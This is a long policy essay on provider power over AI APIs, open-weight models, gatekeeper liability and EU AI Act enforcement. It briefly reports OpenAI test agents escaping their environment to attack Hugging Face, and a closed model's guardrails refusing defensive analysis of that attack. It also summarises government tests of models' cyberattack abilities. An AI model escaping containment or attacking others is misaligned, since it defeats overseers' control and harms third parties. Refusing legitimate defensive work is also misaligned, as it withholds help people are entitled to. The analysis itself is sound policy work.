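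### Moving a bank's chatbot to another provider

A rival's good model helps a customer only if the customer can switch to it. Suppose the bank in Chile has built a customer service chatbot on one provider's API and wants to switch to another's.

When a bank switches models, its programmers must first rewrite the code that sends requests, reads replies and lets the model look up a balance in the bank's systems. They must also revise the model's instructions, which they have probably adjusted over months to suit the old model. If the bank has fine-tuned the old model, it must repeat that work on the new one.

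The bank then has to test the new chatbot. It can replay several thousand past questions, compare the new answers with the old ones, and check for wrong advice, leaked account details and refusals of harmless requests. The new model may do better on average and still fail on questions the old one handled well. Meanwhile, the bank's lawyers negotiate the price, how long the provider keeps customers' messages and how much notice it must give before ending the service. The notice period matters because the bank has to keep the old chatbot running until the new one is ready. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, which would be too short for most of this work.

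Suppose the move costs $60,000 and the new model saves $5,000 a month. The bank needs a year to recover the cost, and at the recent pace about seven more models will have taken first place by then. The bank would be sensible to ignore most of them. The old provider can also worsen its terms without losing the bank, as long as the total loss to the bank is less than the cost of leaving. The provider has this power even in a market where it must compete for every new customer.

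Staying with a provider can also be expensive. According to Brookings, hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations when OpenAI changed how customers accessed GPT-3.5. A bank that has to retest its chatbot anyway after such a change may decide it is a good time to switch providers.

The bank can make switching easier by supporting several companies' models from the start, as Windsurf and Cursor did. Cloud companies also offer platforms that give customers access to many models. Microsoft's had nearly 1,700 in May 2024, according to the FTC report. But a bank that relies on such a platform becomes more dependent on the cloud company, which can see what the bank uses and also sells its own competing models.

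### Power held by a group

The claim that customers have no substitute is therefore too strong for most uses of AI. Many companies sell models good enough for a chatbot, and a bank that plans ahead can switch. The claim is more plausible for customers who need the newest capabilities or have to change provider at short notice.

A few firms can compete hard and still, as a group, hold power over everyone else, even without conspiring. OpenAI and Anthropic face similar risks of misuse and answer to the same home government. Epoch AI reports that every model to have led its index since 2023 came from the United States. The bank can use one company's offer to get a lower price from the other, but this won't help its engineer if both refuse her because of similar worries.

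## Whether releasing model weights would spread power more widely

If OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse to serve the engineer in Chile, she can still download an open-weight model and run it on her bank's own computers. No outside company could then close her account or read her requests. Critics of API control often imply that developers should make this option easier by publishing the weights of their best models. Defenders doubt that publishing weights would spread power, but the two sides often mean different things by "power".

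### Access for everyone and a say for everyone

Shevlane's first reply, which draws on Hohfeld, is that open release gives users a freedom but no power over each other. If a bank can download a model that finds flaws in software, so can a gang that wants to rob the bank. The bank can't stop the gang from downloading it, and has no vote on which skills the developer trains into the next version.

Shevlane therefore separates two meanings of "democratising" AI. It can mean that a wide range of people can use AI, or that users can collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. He thinks the second meaning is closer to democracy in politics. He argues that publishing a model widens use but can weaken collective influence, because a community can hardly set rules for something everyone already has.

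In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings of the term. It can mean widening the use of AI, its development, the sharing of its profits and other benefits, or its governance, which is about who takes part in decisions about AI. Publishing weights widens use, at least among people with suitable computers, and development, because outsiders can adapt the model. It may also spread the benefits, though a company that makes money from a free model doesn't have to share any of it. Publishing weights doesn't by itself give more people a part in governance. Seger and colleagues warned against treating better access as the whole of democratisation, and gave governance the leading role because someone has to settle conflicts among the other three aims.

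Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July 2026 that it was very important to democratise AI and that more models and more usage were good, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. He was talking about use, which a company can widen by selling cheap API access. Shevlane's claim that open release can undermine democratisation is about governance, so both could be right about the same model.

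Shevlane's reply is sound but limited, because it compares open release with a kind of API control that barely exists, in which users have a say in the rules. The engineer currently has no say in OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules. Publishing the weights would take power away from the provider without giving it to the public, while keeping them private would leave that power with the provider. Publishing is enough if her complaint is that a company can cut her off, but it makes things worse if she is more worried about strangers using the model against her bank.

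The reply therefore supports API control only if the public gains some say in the decisions. Shevlane suggested a central repository that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets which capabilities.

Developers who publish weights can still keep some legal power over their use. The Beijing company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a law-abiding bank may feel bound by it, but the developer can no longer enforce it with technical controls.

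### What a downloaded copy protects against

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that this failed because the model's guardrails couldn't identify the company's work as defensive, Formosa Deportiva reports. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and Jernite said Hugging Face then contained the attack very quickly.

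This is Hugging Face's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in open models, but the case still shows how a refusal can hinder a defender. A programme for verified defenders might have let the company use a stronger model, but only if it had applied and been approved before the attack. Anyone with the weights, including an attacker, could start at once.

Having a copy of the weights also protects the holder from forced changes. A bank that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes, so it doesn't have to retest when a provider retires a model. It also doesn't have to send customers' messages to an outside company.

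Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders inspect it. They can run as many tests as they can afford, examine what happens inside the model and publish what they find without fear of losing access. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026, a coalition of technology companies argued that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". But a model is hard to understand even with the weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers and don't reveal the training data. A congressional report published in November warned that ordinary security checks might miss problems in Chinese open-weight models. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) considered that warning vague and applicable to any AI system. He found it reassuring that the delivery company DoorDash treats all output from such models as untrusted.

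Open models also limit what closed providers can charge. Any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Closed providers must then offer prices and rules that customers prefer to the open alternative, which helps even customers who never switch. According to the congressional report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones.

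American companies have responded to these prices. Uren reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the US token requests handled by OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. This seems to conflict with the earlier research, which found that closed models had about 80% of use. But OpenRouter attracts customers who like to choose among models, so its figures probably overstate the share of open ones. The congressional report points to a bias in the other direction, because OpenRouter has no record of the models that companies run on their own machines.

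Some companies want to modify a model as well as save money. Airbnb told the report's staff that closed models offered limited flexibility, while open ones offered full flexibility. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It therefore had a fallback when OpenAI announced that it would cut Cursor off, even if many users preferred OpenAI's models.

### Who gains most from a free tool

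Shevlane's second reply is that people who already have power may gain most when everyone can get a technology. He compares AI with handcuffs. If every shop sold them, police officers would still be the ones who could lawfully use them to make arrests. Likewise, an employee can't put her boss under AI surveillance just because she can download the software. To benefit from such tools, people also need legal authority, data or money.

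The comparison fits surveillance better than translation or bookkeeping, which a small shop can do with little more than a computer. Both large and small organisations have adopted open models. Palantir, which sells software to governments, announced in July 2026 that it would work with the chip maker Nvidia on custom open-weight models for US government agencies, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. In the same month, 179 start-ups told the White House that companies that could not afford frontier prices needed access to foreign open-weight models to stay in business.

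The handcuffs example also leaves out who has the technology when nobody publishes it. The police had handcuffs before any shop sold them. In April 2026, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase had access to Claude Mythos Preview, while most small companies had no way to get it. Keeping a model private can favour the powerful too. Shevlane concludes only that wider availability has no simple relationship to more equal power.

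A provider can refuse to serve a repressive government, but this works only if that government can't build a comparable model itself. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, said his main fear was that an authoritarian state would build AI more powerful than America's. He thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army and security ministry. Rules about publishing weights would not affect such a model.

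### What an open model still depends on

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. They accept that open models allow some outside scrutiny and can be reused and extended. But besides a model, developers need data, human labour, software tools and a great deal of computing power to build and run an AI system, and large companies control much of this. Those companies can also benefit from openness, because outsiders improve their products for free.

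Kimi K3 illustrates the argument about computing. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, several times the memory of a single AI chip. The bank in Chile could download the file for free, but it would need an expensive group of linked chips to run it, which it would probably rent. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

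A cloud company could close the bank's account too, but the bank could take the same file to another host, where the model would work as before. It could not do that with a closed model unless the provider had chosen to offer it there. The bank would still depend on large companies, but less on any one of them. Widder and colleagues are right that publishing weights does not change who owns computing power, but it does seem to weaken the hold of the company that trained the model. The bank may not need the largest model, since a much smaller one can run a customer service chatbot.

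The holder of a copy also depends on the developer for the next version, and companies change their minds about publishing weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 4, but Epoch AI lists its successor, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but kept some of its best, including Qwen3-Max, behind an API. At the recent pace of progress, a copy that is close to the frontier today will be well behind it in a year. The developer can't take the copy back, but it can still decide who keeps up by withholding later versions.

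The Manhattan Institute similarly complains that American companies release open models voluntarily and irregularly, so nobody can plan around the releases. The leading developers don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their models' answers. These developers are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes requiring any company that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a fixed schedule, once the models pass independent risk tests. This would reduce the company's control over when it publishes.

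### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Because scores on its index are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5% of these runs. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

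The average difference in scores was eight points, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent pace, which is closer to the stricter estimate. The true gap may be larger, because the comparison leaves out some of the leading companies' most capable models, which they have not released. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to do well on public ones. The gap has not closed steadily, since Epoch AI's earlier analysis of data from January 2023 to October 2025 found an average lag of three months.

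Kimi K3 appeared after that analysis, on 16 July 2026. It scored about five points below Claude Fable 5, then the leader, on Epoch AI's index. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found a wider gap when they tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, but significantly worse than the best closed models at turning known flaws into working attacks. It never completed the most serious kind of attack in that test, while the best closed models did so in about half of the tasks.

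Kimi K3 completed a long attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models managed six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. But the simulation had no defenders, and the results were preliminary and came from a small number of tests.

The institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore shows how capable the models are, but is less informative about how much help a member of the public could get from each. An attacker whom every closed provider refuses may get more help from the weaker open model, as Hugging Face did for defence. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported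 in *Import AI 465* that AISI, the British institute, had separately found the gap in cyber abilities shrinking this year.

Such a lag may persist even as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance a developer can reach as

p = f(i)

where i is its spending on computation, and f improves each year as chips and algorithms get better. For a fixed p, the necessary spending falls, so more people can reach the same level. They call this the access effect. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. For a fixed i, performance rises, which they call the performance effect, and it benefits the richest developers as well. Abilities therefore spread, but the biggest spenders usually reach new ones first.

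The value of that lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on many tasks has a ceiling. Once a chatbot answers nearly every question correctly, a better model adds little and followers catch up. In a direct contest, however, a small lead can still decide the outcome. A leading developer can also use its model to repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing.

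Publishing weights lets people skip the cost of training and pay only to run the model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the computation needed for training grows with the square of a model's size. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times as large, which took a hundred times as much computation to train. People who only run models should therefore catch up much faster than people who train their own. But this shows only what they could afford to run, and a developer would still have to give them access to the model.

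### The July 2026 letters

Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley because it nearly matched frontier American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 17 July, Dean Ball, a strategy director at OpenAI and former White House adviser, wrote that open models could not be governed once published. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* reports his view that Washington did not need to ban them, because vague guidance from each agency would create enough legal risk to make regulated companies back away.

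Two letters opposed restrictions. The 179 start-ups wrote on 22 July through the Little Tech Association. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that open weights strengthen competition and keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They admitted that nobody can control a model after its release or easily trace altered versions, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power.

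More than 270 companies had signed within two weeks, according to AI Central. They included Google, Amazon and, despite Ball's post, OpenAI. Cognition and SpaceX, the companies behind Windsurf and Cursor, also signed, but Anthropic did not.

Many signatories would profit from open models. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of them could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers that run them. This fits the argument of Widder and colleagues, because these companies can support free models without giving up their control of computing. The letter could still be right about prices and dependence, but the competition it describes is mostly among developers, and the cloud companies lose little from that.

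Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals.

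The letter's signatories expected wide access to help defenders, but he thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. He wanted the government to restrict sales of chips to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Central observes that these proposals also suit Anthropic's business, since the first two protect its investment in training.

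The disagreement about safety is largely factual, and the answer may differ between fields. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, so giving defenders a good model early may do more good than harm. The same may not be true in biology, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a pathogen that quickly. Amodei's proposal to test each model before release at least allows for this difference, unlike a general rule for or against open weights.

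By late November, the United States had not moved towards a general ban on open-weight models. A White House official said on 24 November that the administration had always strongly supported them, though it was considering tougher action against Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The congressional report described Chinese open releases as a strategy to make other countries dependent. Uren thought the United States would do better to build up its own open models, because American companies would otherwise keep choosing cheap Chinese ones.

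The government has been less demanding about testing open models than Amodei wanted. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary tests before release, which exempted open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relied on unnamed people quoted in the American press, the plan covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Officials might review open models later if the models' abilities jumped, but by then people would already have downloaded the ones that prompted the change.

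## When a private control point makes a law enforceable

If people can reach a model only through an API, the government can order the provider to change it or switch it off, whereas a government that changes its mind about a published model can't recall the copies. This is the main reply from defenders of API control to the objection that it gives providers too much power. They accept that providers have power over their customers, but argue that the state can use this power to enforce its own rules.

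### From a known company to a working rule

An API provider holds a control point, a position from which one actor can allow, observe or stop what many others do. Suppose its home state passes a law against helping unverified customers write programs that break into other people's computers. Defenders of API control expect the state to be able to enforce this law in five steps:

1. It identifies the provider. Only a few companies offer frontier models, and each has offices, managers and bank accounts.
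2. It imposes a duty, such as checking who a customer is before answering certain requests.
3. It inspects the provider's records to see whether the company did so.
4. It punishes a breach, for example with a fine. A company whose staff and data centres are in the country can't easily escape this.
5. It orders the provider to withdraw a harmful capability, which removes it for every customer at once.

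A duty of this kind is an enforceable hook, meaning that it binds whoever holds the control point and carries sanctions the holder can't easily escape. Without the provider, officials would have to find each misuser separately. Many would be anonymous or abroad, and the police would usually hear of them only after an attack.

Each step can still go wrong. Inspectors who arrive on day 40 learn little if the provider deletes its records after 30 days. A company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Withdrawing the ability to find software flaws also takes it away from the people who fix them.

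Large companies may be easier to police than small ones. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable* describes research suggesting that the public notices large companies' misconduct more readily and that these companies have more to lose from court damages and bad publicity. If so, a concentrated market could help the regulator, though large companies can also lobby against legal duties.

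Shevlane's comparison with shops that may not sell alcohol to minors shows how this could work. Police would struggle to catch teenagers drinking, because there are many of them and they drink in private. Shops are fewer and stay in one place, and each can check a customer's age before selling alcohol. The legislature still sets the legal age, even though private businesses enforce it.

Age is easier to check than purpose, however. A shop assistant can read a date of birth from a card, but no document proves that someone asking about a software flaw intends to fix it. A closer comparison, which Shevlane also mentions, is with laboratories that make DNA to order. They have to screen each order because a customer could use the same service for medical research or for a biological weapon.

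### Something for the state to grasp

Shevlane made the argument at more length in his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, for which he interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. He calls the complaint about centralised power "spot on" in one sense, because an API can prevent misuse only if the company controls what its users do. But he argues that keeping the most powerful systems behind APIs would not just move power to the companies, because governments could also regulate AI better.

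His reason is that states rarely create the means of enforcing a law from nothing. He cites the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that the state can operate only on the basis of existing power relations. For example, governments have employers deduct income tax because employers already pay the wages.

Shevlane illustrates the point with the European Union's 2021 draft of its AI Act, which placed duties on the "provider" of a system, including managing risks throughout the system's life and taking care over its training data. Suppose a research group trains and publishes a language model, and a company then adapts it and builds an application on it. The research group would have chosen most of the data but wouldn't count as a provider, because it wouldn't be putting the model into service. The company would be doing that, but only after someone else had made the most important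 choices, so some of the duties would apply to nobody.

If the research group had kept the model behind an API, it would have had to decide who could build on the model. It could have admitted only other researchers, and the draft would not have applied. It could also have admitted companies and either accepted the draft's duties or allowed only low-risk applications.

Enforcement would also be easier. OpenAI could see how thousands of smaller firms were using GPT-3. Officials who wanted to stop applications that exploit elderly people could check that OpenAI allowed none instead of searching the whole market. OpenAI's monitoring also uncovered abuses, such as sexual stories about children that some users were producing with a storytelling application.

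The OpenAI staff whom Shevlane interviewed welcomed regulation. One said that small companies should not be deciding what people may do with the technology, but had to do so while there were no decent rules. This is easy for a company to say before anyone has proposed a specific rule. Shevlane joined DeepMind in April 2022, after drafting the thesis, and disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

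He also draws a parallel with the hill peoples in James Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Scott suggests that they avoided writing partly to stay out of the reach of nearby states. AI researchers who publish everything achieve something similar by the opposite method, because when everyone owns a model, officials have no single owner to regulate.

Shevlane is less hopeful than this argument suggests. He doubts that any of the three ways of controlling research he studied, including the API, could cope with AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity's survival. OpenAI could control how people used GPT-3, but not the methods for building a similar model, and once a laboratory announces a result, others try to reproduce it. Later events support his point about copying. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a rule that relies on the leading providers may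 be effective for only that long.

Shevlane's proposed remedy is for companies to keep more of the research as trade secrets and for governments to regulate those companies. That would make the control point last longer but concentrate AI development further. He acknowledges the risk that companies can't be trusted to build AI safely and that governments can't be trusted to make them do so.

### How design limits the law

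Legal scholars had a similar debate about the internet. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, argued in the 1990s that software regulates behaviour much as law does, because its design determines what people can do with it. In *The Code Is the Law* (1999), he wrote that the question was whether software would regulate openly and in line with fundamental values. He thought that open code made this easier, because anyone with the skill can read it, but that companies with closed code could meet the same standard if they published their rules.

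Software that users can alter is hard for the state to use to enforce rules. In *The Limits in Open Code*, Lessig (1999) distinguishes rules that people have a lasting desire to evade from rules that they don't. Chatbot users have no reason to evade the rule that sets the format of their messages. But some want to remove a filter that blocks help with break-ins, and they can do so if they have downloaded the model. Lessig concluded that open code limits the power of the state.

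Lessig and Shevlane therefore largely agree about the mechanism but value it differently. Shevlane worries about technology that society can't regulate. Lessig saw some protection in technology that governments find hard to control, and compared the internet's structure to the separation of powers in the American constitution.

In *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006), the internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain found that American courts and lawmakers had mostly imposed duties on companies that carry or host online activity when those companies already monitored their users or could easily do so. They had not required anyone to redesign the technology. Frontier providers already check identities and record requests, so requiring them to do this properly would fit the pattern.

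But the law can also discourage monitoring. In 1995, a New York court held the online service Prodigy liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory post. Prodigy had presented itself as a family service and removed offensive posts. Four years earlier, its rival CompuServe had escaped liability because a court wrongly believed that it couldn't screen what users uploaded. A company comparing the two cases would conclude that it was safer not to monitor users' posts. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision by statute.

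An AI law could repeat this mistake if it punished only providers that monitor. A law that covered hosted models but exempted published ones would also give developers a reason to publish theirs. The leading companies would probably not give up most of their revenue to avoid a reporting duty, but a smaller rival might.

Zittrain also foresaw how services like today's APIs would help regulators. He observed that software was changing from a finished product into a service that its maker could keep adjusting after the sale, which meant a government could demand an adjustment. An API takes this further because the customer never has a copy of the software.

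### When a third party should have to prevent a wrong

A law that holds providers responsible for their customers' misuse treats them as gatekeepers, private parties that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman described the people whom the law enlists in this way as "de facto cops on the beat". He examined when such a law makes sense, discussing cases such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

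As Zittrain reports them, Kraakman set four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers themselves would deter it.
2. Gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. The law can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

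Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, such as an honest client whose accountant becomes too cautious to help.

Later writers have found these conditions hard to satisfy. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that a gatekeeper law, combined with existing penalties for individuals and companies, must prevent wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives. If a country could deter the same attacks more cheaply by hiring more police, it would have no good reason to burden providers.

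### Four cases

*A customer misuses an API.* This case fits Kraakman's conditions best. The first condition is serious misconduct that penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter. A criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals in another country meets it, because police there may never catch him. Having a chatbot write a school essay doesn't, since the misconduct is less serious and the school can punish the student.

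Providers have some reason to act anyway, because a disaster would damage their reputations. But they lose revenue with each account they close, and they bear only part of the harm their customers cause. The second condition therefore probably holds for grave harms.

Kraakman distinguished three roles a gatekeeper can play, and a provider can play all three. As a bouncer, it turns people away for simple reasons, such as a failed identity check. As a chaperone, it watches what a customer does over time. As a whistleblower, it reports suspicious conduct to the authorities. Screening customers at the start takes little effort, but a patient attacker can prepare for the check. Watching requests over months should catch more misuse, but the provider also learns much more about its honest customers.

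The fourth condition is easier to meet where providers already have the necessary systems. The third is harder, because attackers still get past safeguards and a blocked customer may go to someone else.

*A person runs downloaded weights.* The misconduct may be just as serious, but the developer can no longer withhold anything, so the third condition fails. Something similar happened with Grokster, which distributed a program for sharing music files. It stopped after the US Supreme Court ruled against it in 2005, but the copies people already had kept working, and similar programs were available elsewhere.

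The developer of an open-weight model, like an API provider, is usually a known company, so a state can still require it to test the model before releasing the weights. An API adds the chance to correct a mistake after release.

A state can also look for other gatekeepers. A cloud company could close the account of someone who rents computers to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but it couldn't stop someone from running a small model on a laptop. Zittrain expected that when regulators ran out of intermediaries, they would turn to the makers of operating systems and security software, who could disable a forbidden program on people's own machines. He opposed this because he thought it was too powerful a tool.

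*A provider uses its own model internally.* The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example. Structured access relies on customer controls such as identity checks and account closures, which didn't apply to these agents because OpenAI itself was the user.

Kraakman's conditions don't really apply either, since he wrote about people who could prevent wrongs committed mainly by others. When a company's own system causes harm, the law can hold the company directly responsible.

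The home state still has a known company to regulate, but it needs to impose duties on it that don't depend on customer accounts. A regulator that saw only customers' requests would have no warning of agents running inside the company. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, argued for rules covering development as well as release. They wanted developers to register and report to regulators, assess dangerous capabilities before release and let outside experts examine their models. They also suggested that a state might license the development of frontier models.

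*A provider is beyond the state's jurisdiction.* The provider may have all the technical controls of an API and could use them to prevent the misconduct, but the law can't induce it to, so the third and fourth conditions fail for legal rather than technical reasons. An American regulator faces this problem with a Chinese company that has no staff or assets in the United States, and a Chilean regulator may face it with an American company.

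The state can order a local gatekeeper, such as an internet company, to block the service, but determined users often get around such blocks by disguising their location. A foreign provider may still obey if it earns a lot in the country, but then the state's influence comes from the size of the market. The same API can therefore let one government enforce its laws and be almost useless to another.

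### How many misusers a provider might stop

Blocking people from a model prevents less misuse when they can switch to a substitute, such as a rival's model or a downloaded one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and the provider detects and blocks 800 of them. If half of those switch to a substitute and the rest give up, the provider has stopped 400 people. Another 400 continue elsewhere, and 200 were never caught.

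If N is the number of would-be misusers, d the share the provider detects and s the share of blocked misusers who find a substitute, then

number stopped = N × d × (1 − s)

With the same 1,000 people and 80% detection, the result changes with s as follows:

| Blocked misusers who find a substitute | Stopped | Still misusing a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 200 |
| 25% | 600 | 400 |
| 50% | 400 | 600 |
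| 75% | 200 | 800 |
| 90% | 80 | 920 |

Better detection can't make up for easy substitution. If 90% of blocked misusers find a substitute, even a provider that detects everyone stops only 100. In the original example, raising detection from 80% to 95% stops another 75 people, while lowering the substitute rate from 50% to 25% stops another 200.

This is a reason to prefer a law to one company's policy, because a provider acting alone can't make its rivals more careful. Suppose that, of the 400 people who found a substitute, 200 went to other providers in the same country and 200 downloaded a model. A law then requires every provider to screen as well as the first, so the rivals detect 80% of their 200, or 160. If all 160 give up, the total stopped rises from 400 to 560. That total is probably too high, since some of them would probably download a model instead.

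Screening also blocks some honest customers. If the provider has 100,000 of them and wrongly refuses 1%, it turns away 1,000 people to stop 400. That may be worthwhile if the 400 would have attacked hospitals, but not if they would have sent junk mail.

The calculation treats all misusers alike, which probably makes the controls look better than they are. The most determined misusers are the most likely to find a substitute, and they may also do the most damage. But a substitute may be worse than the original, as Kimi K3 was in the government tests of cyberattacks. An attacker who has to use a weaker model may fail, or may take so long that defenders repair the flaw first.

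### Will, skill and legitimacy

A control point makes regulation possible, but the state still needs the will to regulate, the knowledge to do it and a legitimate claim to decide. Kraakman's examples included proposals to punish employers who hired unauthorised migrants. Employers looked like natural gatekeepers because they are easy to find and decide whom to hire. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* nevertheless describes a "chronic failure" of efforts to enlist them, and proposes giving private parties, such as informants, a reason to report employers who don't comply. A state with the power to inspect an AI provider may likewise never use it.

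Regulators also need the skill to judge which of the millions of requests they might have access to matter, and much of that expertise is inside the companies. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law, and they warned that regulators might stifle useful innovation or move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

A convenient control point can also distort what officials pay attention to. Shevlane noticed that people who set up controls on AI research tended to start from what they could control and then concentrate on the risks those controls could address. OpenAI's API dealt with misuse of GPT-3 but did little about the spread of the ideas behind it. A regulator who relies on API records may become good at catching customers who break the rules but neglect what providers do with their own models.

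The rules also need a legitimate source. Shevlane defends API control as a way to make collective decisions about AI, but only for democratic countries. A government can use the same five steps to identify a provider's critics and cut off their access. Even a democratic government may act badly in a crisis, and Zittrain feared that very effective tools would turn a short panic into lasting restrictions. He accepted ease of enforcement as one reason to adopt a rule, but thought it shouldn't be the decisive one.

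A legal duty also doesn't make the provider answerable to the people it screens. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how some American regulators already require firms to inspect the businesses they deal with and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. This helps agencies with few staff, but the article warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The provider could refuse the engineer in Chile more often than before, because the law punishes it for helping an attacker but not for turning away someone honest. She would need a right to know the reason and to have someone else review the decision.

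## What current AI laws can require of a provider

By December 2026, the European Union had legal powers for all five steps, from identifying a provider to making it withdraw a model. American states with frontier AI laws can do less. They mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Most of these duties apply to the company that develops a model, whether it sells access through an API or releases the weights. The use of an API matters most when a government wants a model withdrawn.

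### The EU's four powers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. Providers must document each model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm, as having "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

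The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The Commission can start by requesting documents and other information. Each request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

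The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. *Article 92* of the Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access through an API or by other means. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that this access may include the weights, the servers that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. Inspectors can therefore see far more of a model than any API customer can. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do.

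Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. If the provider offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

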